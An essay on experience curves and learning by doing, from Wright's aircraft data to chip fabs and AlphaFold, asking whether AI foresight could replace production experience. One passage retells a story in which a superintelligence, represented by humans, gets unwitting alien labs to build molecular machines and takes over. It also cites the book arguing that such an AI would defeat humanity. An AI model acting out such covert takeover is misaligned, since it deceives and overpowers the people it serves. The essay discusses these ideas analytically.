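# Learning by doing, experience curves, and whether foresight can replace cumulative production

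## Experience curves and the question they raise

The experience curve, or Wright's law, is the observed pattern that a product's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units made since production began, so one doubling runs from the 100th unit to the 200th, and the next from the 200th to the 400th. Engineers and economists have found the pattern in aircraft, ships, machine tools, chemicals, semiconductors and solar panels.

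They agree much less about why it holds. After making 10,000 units, the people who run a factory have learned which part warps, which bolt works loose, and which order of assembly wastes time. It is unclear whether they had to make 10,000 units to learn this, or whether a good enough designer could have worked it out before the factory opened.

### Wright's aircraft and the formula

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the pattern in 1936. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* traces Wright's interest to the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane. Wright plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence and found a straight line on logarithmic scales. The data were sparse, covering fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

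According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the labour hours needed for the Nth airframe (roughly, the aircraft without its engines and weapons) were proportional to N^(−1/3), so the eighth airframe took half the hours of the first. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gave the version that managers remember, in which the fourth plane needed 80% of the labour of the second, the eighth 80% of the fourth, and the hundredth 80% of the fiftieth. Hirschmann also credited the commander of an Ohio air base with first observing the pattern in 1925, so Wright was probably not the first to notice it.

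In general form the curve is:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is a unit's number in the sequence, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of x. The learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls when cumulative production doubles, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The 1,000th unit, after almost ten doublings, costs about $11. Reducing the cost by another 20% takes 1,000 more units, and the next 20% reduction takes 2,000 more. In this formula the cost never stops falling, but each 20% reduction takes twice as many additional units as the one before.

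C(x) can mislead because it may stand for the cost of the xth unit, as above, or for the average cost of all units up to the xth. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guidance, links the average version with Wright. If the average follows the curve in the example, the 1,000th unit costs only about 7% as much as the first.

Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle is a large-scale example of this pattern. Mishina reports that direct labour per airframe fell from an average of 142,837 hours for the five planes delivered in September 1941 to 15,316 hours by August 1944. In a curve fitted to the monthly data, labour hours fall 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative production. Total cost does not necessarily fall as steeply as labour. The price the government paid fell only from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials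 made up most of the cost of an airplane.

### Yield, ramp and the learning cycle

A simple example shows how costs can fall along such a curve. Suppose a factory moulds plastic lids for jars. On the first day it makes 1,000 lids, and 600 of them seal. Its yield, the share of units that work, is 60%. If each lid costs six cents to mould, each working lid costs ten cents. At a yield of 95%, a working lid would cost about 6.3 cents, with no change in wages or the price of plastic.

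To get there, the staff measure the 400 rejects and see that most have warped on one side. They trace the warp to a mould that cools unevenly, change the cooling, and run another batch. A learning cycle like this one consists of making units, finding what is wrong, working out the cause and changing the process. The next batch may reveal a hairline crack that the warping had hidden, and the staff then start another cycle. The ramp is the period between the factory's first lids and full volume at an acceptable yield, and it usually contains many such cycles. Its length depends on how many cycles the staff need and how long each one takes, which includes the time for moulding, measuring and altering machines as well as for working out the cause.

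Real cycles look much like this. Levitt, List and Syverson studied a car assembly plant in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012), and Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* retells two of the faults they describe. In one case, two neighbouring components sometimes fitted badly. Staff found that the shape of one moulded part varied too much, and fixed the problem by slightly changing the chemical make-up of the plastic. In the other, workers were not always bolting down an interior part firmly enough, so the plant changed the assembly procedure and had other workers check the bolt. *Learning by Doing* (2012), a summary of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that each tenfold rise in cumulative production halved the average defect rate, which works out at a fall of about 19% per doubling.

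Partway through the year, the plant added a second shift. After a week of training, the new workers matched the first shift's defect rate on their first full day. They needed to be taught what the plant had learned, but they needed hardly any production experience of their own. However, the first shift had already built the cars that exposed the faults, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone could have had that knowledge before the first car was built.

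### Several things improve at once

"Learning by doing" means improvement that comes from making or using a product in its real setting. Costs can also fall for many other reasons.

Workers get quicker with practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, note that psychologists have found a similar curve for individuals at tasks such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text. Engineers fix the process, as with the plastic at the car plant, and may also redesign the product to make it easier to build. Scale matters separately, because a plant making 300 units a month can divide the work more finely and spread its tooling costs over more units than a plant making five. Some improvements come from outside, when a factory buys better machines or materials that another industry developed.

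Wright's own list of causes mixed these together. Mishina quotes him as citing greater proficiency of the workman, fewer changes to disconcert him, set-up time spread over more units, and standard tooling that lets less skilled workers do the job. In 1776 Adam Smith gave nearly the same reasons for the productivity of a pin factory, which he attributed to the division of labour in a large operation rather than to cumulative output. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, sorts Wright's causes into three and finds that only one is unambiguously learning by the organisation. The others would fit ordinary economies of scale just as well.

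The B-17 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Redesign probably explains little of the fall in hours, since Boeing had frozen the basic design before mass production began. But monthly output rose from five planes to a peak of 362 as cumulative output grew, so scale and experience increased together. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden is a clearer case. *Learning by Doing* (Ferguson, 1969) reports that the works had no new investment for fifteen years and presumably no important change of method, yet output per worker rose by about 2% a year. Without new machinery, practice and small fixes are the natural explanation.

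How much of the early curve a producer can skip depends on the mix of causes behind the falling cost. Engineers can plan a large plant from the start, and better machines from other industries arrive whether or not the factory is running. Process fixes are harder to make early, because someone has to know about a fault before fixing it. Mishina adds that elapsed time might measure experience as well as output does, in which case "learning by thinking" would be a better name than "learning by doing". Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in cost is caused by accumulated production itself.

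### From airframes to growth theory and business strategy

For a quarter of a century, the curve was used mostly to plan aircraft production. Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971) made it part of the theory of economic growth. Economists already knew that additional machinery alone could not explain rising incomes, and they usually accounted for the rest by assuming that technology improved over time. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that they gave policymakers nothing to act on, since policy cannot change how fast time passes.

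Arrow instead made technical progress depend on experience. Ballandonne (2015), in *Creating Increasing Returns*, finds that the philosopher John Dewey's views on education influenced the phrase "learning by doing", and that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, influenced the form of the equation. Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment. Geanakoplos attributes this partly to Arrow's conclusion from psychology that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repeating old ones. New machines keep creating new problems. In this theory, a firm that invests also produces knowledge as a by-product, and a policy that raises investment can speed up technical progress.

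The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, named the pattern the "experience curve" in 1966 and extended it from labour to all costs. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, by BCG's founder Bruce Henderson, describes a client who kept cutting costs for years but barely survived because larger competitors were further down the same curve. The strongest evidence came from semiconductors, where the consultants compared industry prices with cumulative industry volume. Some products' prices held steady for a long time and then dropped steeply, while others fell by about 25% with every doubling of cumulative volume.

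Under the business rule that followed, the company with the largest market share accumulates experience fastest, so its costs fall below those of its rivals, which helps it keep its share. A later BCG retrospective says the theory guided investment and pricing decisions through the 1970s, but concedes that in some industries it is no longer enough on its own. Henderson considered the effect beyond question but admitted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism. Thompson is more critical, arguing that direct evidence does not adequately support the step from a correlation between cost and volume to a theory of organisational learning with large strategic consequences.

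### How fast costs fall

BCG put the typical learning rate at 20% to 30% for total costs, after inflation. Henderson gave 10% to 15% for labour hours on repetitive tasks, well below Wright's figure for airframes. Rates vary more widely than this across products. Goff, a mathematician writing about energy subsidies, collects estimates from 1.4% for hydroelectric power to 24% for solar. For nuclear power, onshore wind and some gas plants, the published ranges include negative rates, meaning that costs rose as builders installed more. Goff takes this as a sign that other forces were pushing costs up, since building more of something should not in itself make it more expensive.

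Small differences in the rate compound as cumulative production grows. The last column below applies the formula to a thousandfold increase. Those figures are calculated, and few products have followed a single curve over so large an increase.

| Product | Learning rate | Share of original cost left after a thousandfold increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric power | 1.4% | 87% | Goff |
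| US shale oil | 3–4% | 67–74% | Goff |
| Wind power | 15% | 20% | Goff |
| Aircraft (labour hours) | 20% | 11% | Hirschmann |
| Semiconductors (prices) | about 25% | 6% | Henderson |
| B-17 bomber (labour hours) | 27.9% | 4% | Mishina |
| Laser diodes | 40–45% | 0.3–0.6% | BCG |
| Hard-disk drives | about 50% | 0.1% | BCG |

### Why the answer matters for advanced AI

Advanced AI could make thinking fast and cheap while production stays slow and expensive. Many copies of an AI system, working at once, might find out in minutes why a batch of plastic lids warped, but the next batch would still need time to cool, and a new mould would still need cutting. The gap would be widest for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Boeing received its first large order for the B-17 in July 1940, delivered the first of those planes in September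 1941 and reached peak output in March 1944. How soon a new AI-designed technology could exist in large numbers depends partly on how much better thinking could shorten such a timetable.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much foresight could save. At a learning rate of 20%, if a maker could start at the cost others reach with their 1,000th unit, its first ten units would cost about a sixth of the usual total. Its first thousand would cost about two-thirds of the usual total, because an ordinary producer achieves most of the same savings along the way. Foresight of this kind would therefore save the largest share of the cost at the start of production and for products that nobody makes in large numbers.

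There are three broad positions on whether such a head start is possible. One is that production must come first, because much of what a maker needs to know can be learned only by making real units on real machines. Another is that foresight can replace production, because a good enough designer could use theory, simulation or laboratory trials to find and remove the defects before factory production starts, which is called learning before doing. The third is that a more intelligent maker learns more from each unit, and so would still have to produce, but could reach low costs and high yields after making far fewer units.

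## The view that knowledge of production comes only from producing

People who think production must come first believe that much of what a factory's staff need to know is specific to its equipment and building. A designer can know the physics of plastic, the specification of the moulding machine and the exact shape of the lid, and still not know that the mould in that building cools unevenly on one side.

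In the strong version of this view, nobody can foresee anything useful about production, so being a better designer doesn't help. In the modest version, a new and complicated product needs some trials at realistic scale before anyone can make it well, however good the theory. Hardly anyone defends the strong version, and engineers routinely calculate loads, temperatures and flow rates before they build anything. When Ruthenis argued in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that practical experience is only one way to find out how a domain works, a commenter replied that he was attacking a straw man. The commenter wrote that people who stress experience accept that theory helps and insist only on some contact with reality.

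### Why a chip factory cannot simply simulate its yield

An engineer who builds and deploys AI models at a Samsung chip factory in the United States has made a detailed case for the modest version. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss risks from AI, the engineer asked what would happen to chip production if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI).

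AGI would greatly speed up the thinking in each learning cycle. The engineer suggests that process, equipment and yield engineers might work 100 to 1,000 times faster. The wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, would move no faster. Each wafer passes through thousands of steps, which can take months. Factories making the most advanced chips have historically spent one to two years on such cycles. Suppose one cycle takes twelve weeks, ten for the wafers and two for the analysis. Making the analysis 1,000 times faster would shorten the cycle by only about a sixth.

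The engineer thinks simulating the wafers to avoid the wait would fail for several reasons, one of which is that distant steps interact. A change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350, and existing models don't fully capture such effects. A process with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps, and although most presumably don't matter, someone has to find out which ones do.

A single defect can also have several causes, alone or in combination: contamination, a machine drifting out of adjustment, uneven materials and the pattern on the chip. AI could sort through the possibilities faster than people, but it would need data on real defects, and the engineer reports that sensors often miss the relevant signal. When they do, more thought about the same data may not help, and the staff have to run a trial that exposes the cause.

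Some failures appear only at volume. A pattern that works on test wafers may fail when the factory runs 1,000 wafers a day. One possible reason is that the fault is rare. If it affects one wafer in 10,000, a test of 100 wafers has about a 1% chance of showing it, but at 1,000 wafers a day it should occur roughly every ten days. Of the post's points, this one ties knowledge most closely to cumulative production, since even a clever observer needs many units to see a rare event. However, a designer who understood the mechanism might predict the fault before it occurred.

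The engineer also expects new types of defect to appear as production grows, and argues, less convincingly, that nobody can simulate something they don't know exists. A simulation built from the underlying physics can produce effects that its makers never thought of. But it must include the physics and starting conditions that cause the defects, which may require too much computation or be too hard to measure.

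The post gives no yield data on how often each of these problems arises. The engineer explains that companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

### How much AI would add to chip output

The engineer estimates that AGI would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. Growth for all chips would rise from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%, and growth for the advanced chips used in AI would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years at those rates, the world would be making roughly 8% to 11% more advanced chips than it would have otherwise.

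Humanoid robots would hardly change the estimate. Machines already do almost everything in an advanced chip factory except maintenance and repair, and the engineer guesses that perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1% to production.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of existing bottlenecks but much less sure what AGI could do, and calls the 20% to 30% figure "ultimately a guess".

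Even if the low estimate for output growth is right, foresight could still play a large role, because much of the limit on growth comes from construction and the slow supply of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The engineer expects better planning to save three to six months on a building project that takes 18 to 38 months. A designer who could predict every defect would still have to wait for the building and the machines. With both in place, a factory might reach a good yield after far fewer wafers than usual without having much effect on world output within three years.

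### Skills that nobody has written down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, supplied an older argument for the view. People who can ride a bicycle usually can't say how they keep their balance, and philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. Polanyi thought that factories depend on it too. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) describes Polanyi's work in industrial research and quotes the claim that even cloth and steel manufacture involve "unspecifiable know-how". In a lecture from the early 1960s, Polanyi said that anyone who claims an invention also claims that people will overcome all the difficulties of developing it, and that this claim "has to be tested in practice".

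Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied such a case among laser physicists. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, later known as the TEA laser. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Physicists had published a good deal about the device, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

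The laboratories with working lasers could not have told their visitors everything, because they did not fully understand the device themselves. One developer had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossibly difficult. A second British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, which showed that the precision that looked essential on paper hardly mattered in practice.

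Secrecy was a simpler cause of some of the failures. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer information to competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it.

Some of the missing knowledge could also have been written in a sentence. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The builders who failed did not know that the lead's length mattered. Anyone who knew could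 have written "keep this lead short", and a physicist who suspected the lead could have calculated its inductance.

AI weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because an AI system does not have to put a skill into words to pass it on. If one system learned to build the laser, its owners could copy the system, including anything it had learned but could not explain. Even people can sometimes pass on production knowledge quickly, as the second shift at the car plant showed. But copying only spreads knowledge that one system already has, so some system still has to get the first laser working. A copy sent to another factory will also have to work with machines that the original never handled. Tacit knowledge explains well why a second factory struggles to repeat what the first one does, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have planned the first factory properly.

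### Small differences that nobody has measured

Another argument is that tiny differences can have large effects. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified pinball table with no slope or friction, on which a ball bounces between three round posts. Each post has a radius of 2 cm, with a 5 cm gap between posts.

Suppose the position of the ball's path is uncertain by a tiny distance d. Because the post is curved, a ball that arrives a distance d to one side meets the surface at an angle that differs by at least d/R. The rebound doubles this difference to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next post, the uncertainty in its position has grown to at least:

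d × 2L/R = 5d

After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is 5¹² times its original size, or about 244 million times. If it began at the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres), it is now 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a post, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next post or miss it. Reducing the initial uncertainty ten-thousandfold, from a thousandth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six bounces to the forecast. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing it much further, however intelligent they are.

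Heninger does not discuss factories, but the argument would apply to any process in which differences too small to measure grow into defects. There are good reasons to doubt that it rules out much foresight. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would apply to humans, who evidently make plans that work. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it predictably. A commenter on a related essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, concludes that intelligence is more about steering events towards a goal than predicting them. Process engineers do something similar when they choose settings at which small variations do no harm.

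AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's argument, also notes that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion when they can't predict its exact course. Yield is a statistic, and a factory can plan its output if it knows that, say, 90% of its chips will work, without knowing which ones. This also partly answers the Samsung engineer's concern that quantum effects make the smallest transistors unpredictable, since quantum theory gives probabilities even where it can't give individual outcomes.

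Another commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* describes the harder problem of real pinball tables, which have worn bumpers and surface irregularities that don't show in a photograph. A human player might need thousands of games to get used to them. The commenter proposes using a camera to record the ball as it crosses every part of the table from several directions and at several speeds, and as it hits the bumpers at different angles. An AI could learn the table this way in far fewer games, but it would still need some. The commenter argues that no intelligence could play at expert level on the first attempt with only a photograph to go on.

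Avoiding chaos does not solve this problem, because the player lacks information about the particular table. Similarly, two machines of the same model may behave slightly differently, so someone has to measure a factory's machines after installing them. But measuring a machine is different from producing with it, and with good enough sensors, the staff might learn most of what they need from a few test pieces.

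### The cost of simulating matter accurately

Even a designer who had every measurement would still have to compute what happens next. A computational physicist who wrote about the limits of superintelligence used the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, to illustrate the difficulty. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and is fundamental to how transistors work. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but every electron affects every other, so an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If each could occupy only ten positions along each of three dimensions, just writing down their state would take (10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

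Physicists therefore use approximations. The physicist compared two common ones, assuming a supercomputer that takes one minute to run the cruder method on 100 electrons. (The count excludes inner electrons, which matter less.) Running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the cruder method and with the fourth power for the more accurate one.

| Electrons | Cruder method | More accurate method |
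|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

In silicon, 10,000 of these electrons would fit in a cube less than four nanometres across. The cruder method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The better method is sometimes almost exact, but is off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. All these calculations are for ideal crystals, so to predict the band gap of an actual block of silicon, someone would also have to measure its impurities, temperature and pressure.

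Engineers can often use models that need much less computation. Astronomers predict the orbits of planets from Newton's laws without simulating atoms. Readers of the physicist's essay pointed to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes by learning from known examples, without solving the full equations. They thought AI might find similar shortcuts for materials. The physicist replied that success on one problem doesn't show that a different problem is equally easy, and that AlphaFold's accuracy was closer to 90% than to 99.9%.

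For many purposes, 90% is enough. The physicist describes how researchers looking for a new material use a rough simulation to reject 90% of the candidates, run slower simulations on the rest, and make only the few that pass. If a factory could choose its process settings this way, it would still run trials but skip most of the bad settings.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argues that most experimentation goes into building models that need little computation and checking that they match reality, and that even then the models hold only in certain circumstances. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured. A laboratory can do many of these experiments, and the resulting model may serve many products. The amount of computation that exact simulation requires is therefore a reason to expect that designers will need real data, but much of that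 data need not come from making the product.

### What would count against the view

The Samsung engineer lists five developments that would change the engineer's mind. Two concern learning. One is a simulation that accurately predicts yield without physical wafer runs. The other is a historical example, perhaps from aircraft or drug manufacture, of automation that removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex system. The remaining three are a rapid rise in the output of lithography machines, a way of making advanced chips without those machines, and concrete that reaches full strength in hours instead of about a month. The engineer sees no plausible route to any of the five.

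The two tests for learning are very hard to pass because they require eliminating physical trials completely. If a better simulation cut the number of trial wafers a factory needed from 10,000 to 100, the modest version of the view would still be true, because the factory would still need some trials, even though 99% of the trial production would be gone. None of the arguments for the view gives a minimum number of units. The argument from rare faults comes closest, because anyone who can find such faults only by observation has to make many units first. How much production a better designer could avoid therefore depends on how many of a factory's faults can be found only by observation, and how many the designer could work out from a few good measurements.

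## The view that a better designer could get it right without producing

People who hold this view start from the fact that every fault has a cause. If uneven cooling warps plastic lids, a designer who knew how the mould would cool could correct the problem before anyone made a lid. They see making thousands of units as only one way to find out how plastic, moulds and machines behave, and often a slow one.

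Thane Ruthenis made the general case in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. The essay is a reply to people who think an AI could not invent something such as nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) without long rounds of trial and error that would give humans time to notice and stop it.

### Rules of thumb without practice

Much of what people gain from practice is a stock of rules of thumb. A moulder might learn that when lids warp on one side, it usually helps to check the cooling. Ruthenis treats such a rule as a recorded correlation: in a given environment, with a given goal, a given action tends to work. Whether it works depends on how the environment is put together and on the goal. If E stands for the structure of the environment and G for the goal, then:

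useful rule = f(E, G)

People who think practice is indispensable would have to add a third input, the results of trials in which someone took various actions. But E already determines those results, so anyone who knew E completely could work them out without running the trials. The trials help only people who don't yet know E, and Ruthenis concludes that any other way of learning E would do as well.

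In one of the essay's examples, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe rereads the rules and quickly sees, without playing a game, that the centre square is a good opening move. Similarly, a mathematician who learns a new theorem in a familiar field doesn't find out how to use it by writing random strings of symbols.

Ruthenis gives two reasons why practice still seems indispensable. It is often the easiest way to learn how something works, because the rules are rarely written down. Practised habits are also faster than reasoning, and nobody could reason through each muscle movement in a fight. A superintelligence would have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, so it would depend less on habit.

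### What the argument takes for granted

The logic is sound, but E has to contain a lot. For the jar lids, it includes the properties of the plastic, the shape of the mould, and the fact that this particular mould cools unevenly. Someone who knows all that already knows why the lids warp. By assuming that the designer knows E, Ruthenis assumes away most of what a factory's staff have to learn. One commenter complained that people want experience in order to gain this knowledge, and wrote, "you're just asserting it as true".

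Ruthenis accepted in the comments that the essay should have explained how people learn a structure they can't see, and gave the example of a rocket. Engineers could learn the physics that governs a rocket from small experiments, many of which would not involve rockets, and then get the rocket right on the first try without building full-size prototypes. They would need data, but not necessarily from anything much like the finished product. This version of the argument is far more plausible because it no longer requires the designer to know E at the start.

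The same commenter noted that the essay named no major physical technology that people had developed without practice. Ruthenis offered only the hypothetical rocket, and explained that engineers don't work this way because it would usually cost far too much. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to confirm from engineering history. The cost also matters to manufacturers, who will keep learning from production as long as that is the cheapest way to learn.

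Another objection in the thread is that small errors add up over a long plan. Suppose a new process has 1,000 steps and a designer has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole process works the first time is only about 37%. However, this designer should expect only one wrong step on average, compared with 50 for a designer who has a 95% chance of getting each step right. Very good foresight could therefore remove nearly all of the learning cycles, but the process might still not work on the first day.

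### How much a fast mind could infer

How far foresight could replace production depends partly on how much a designer could learn from existing data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, wrote a short story about this in 2008 called *That Alien Message*. It is set in a world where one person in a thousand has Einstein's talent. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, getting either brighter or dimmer. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 binary digits that form a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later.

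Scientists spend the decade developing theories of what the picture shows. Two survive, one that it is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it is a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The first 128 digits of the second picture refute the grid theory. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics, and later pictures look much as the scientists expect.

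The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent aliens who run the human universe as a simulation. The humans get access to the aliens' internet, design molecular machines and take over. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. The humans represent a superintelligence, and the aliens represent us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that inference has a limit, since one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even within that limit, if the warped lids had 1,000 equally likely explanations, ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no measurements could in principle find the right one. The staff might learn little more from four hundred rejects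 with the same warp than from the first few.

The difficulty is getting measurements that distinguish between the explanations. The computational physicist who used the band gap to show how much computation simulation takes had earlier replied to the story in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. A light breeze would move them far more. A video of falling apples therefore seems to show that objects don't attract each other. To measure the force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. More video of the same kind would hardly help, because after the first 2,000 frames, another frame adds almost no new information.

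The physicist also asked readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so no amount of thought could have found either law in them. The physicist agrees that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than humans did, but not without the experiments.

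Commenters who defended Yudkowsky thought general relativity might be a natural guess for a superintelligence, since its central equation is short. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be one hypothesis among several, which is easier to accept. For a factory, though, having the right explanation on a list is very different from knowing that it is right. A designer who listed uneven cooling among 1,000 things that could go wrong with a mould would still need to measure the mould, and the list would help mainly by showing what to measure.

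The humans in the story depend on the aliens' experiments. They learn most of what they need from the aliens' physics papers, and they send instructions to alien laboratories to make the molecules. They do the engineering in simulation instead of by trial and error. An unsuspecting alien then mixes the vials, and the machines assemble themselves. Yudkowsky gives no argument that this would work the first time.

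### How long new technology would take

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Their case doesn't require it to invent nanotechnology, but they think it probably could. They discuss the need for experiments in an online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

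People who hold this view accept that even a very fast AI would sometimes have to wait for experiments, as the Samsung engineer said of wafers. But they think the wait can be shortened, because thought can replace some tests and speed up others. An AI might notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many crude tests at once. It might also combine several experiments into one whose results are hard to separate, if separating them takes less time than waiting.

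Sometimes a designer can avoid a test by building something that works whichever theory is true. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the makers of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. A lid factory could do something similar by buying a mould with separately adjustable cooling on each side. The factory would still have to inspect a few lids to set the valves, but it wouldn't have to cut a new mould.

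The evidence for this view from human projects is mixed. Software engineers can test their work cheaply, so they release it with faults and fix them later, while engineers who build space probes can't, so they spend much longer getting the design right. This is good evidence that people substitute thought for trials when trials are expensive. But engineers build probes in ones and twos, at great cost, and a design that works once is not yet one that a factory can make cheaply with few rejects.

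The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. It mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as intelligent people removing a bottleneck, but it looks at least as much like an experience curve, since the fast years came after a decade of slower work.

They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, it could do as much thinking during a ten-week wait for wafers as a person could do in 1,900 years. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement, they write that inventing such technology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they don't expect the testing phase to be very long. They call this their best guess and don't estimate how many tests it would take. They concede that a first design for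 something very new and complicated is almost certain to run into problems.

Most of the supplement is about what physics allows. For example, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 1998 that an artificial red blood cell, built as a tiny diamond or corundum pressure vessel, could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that building one is a separate problem.

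Theory has a good record of predicting what is feasible. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, after other engineers had built and crashed many. Epoch AI admits that it picked favourable examples, and notes that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long an AI of given abilities would take to develop a given technology. Without such estimates, there is little basis for saying whether the testing phase would last weeks or decades.

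### AlphaFold and the data behind it

A commenter argued that no AI could master a particular pinball table from a photograph. Ruthenis replied that nanotechnology is different because data about the laws of physics are everywhere. The best real example in the debate is AlphaFold, which found the shapes of proteins from data that biologists already had but could not fully interpret. Ruthenis sees no strong reason to think that designing molecular machines would be different.

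*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works first time, because other people have already studied the behaviour of its parts thoroughly. It argues that molecular machines have no such parts yet, and that unrelated experiments would not supply the missing data. Yudkowsky replied with the same example, saying that in 2008 this style of reasoning would have ruled out predicting protein shapes, which some people had told him even a superintelligence could not do. His reply is fair as a warning against confident claims of impossibility.

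AlphaFold predicts how a protein will fold from the order of its amino acids, the smaller molecules that form its chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports on a blind test in 2020 that used newly measured structures nobody had published. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A prediction for a medium-sized protein takes about a minute of computing, while measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years.

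AlphaFold was also trained on those slow measurements. By 2021 biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. At six months of one person's work each, that would be 50,000 person-years. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 scientists have contributed to the public archive over five decades. Simulating the physics directly would have needed much less of this data, but it had proved too demanding even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other organisms, and Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 to compare.

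Better use of the data did matter a lot. The team had AlphaFold predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version partly on those. This improved accuracy considerably without any new laboratory work. Researchers who later rebuilt the system found that it performed surprisingly well when trained on as few as 1,000 varied structures. Biologists may therefore have had enough data to solve the problem years before anyone solved it.

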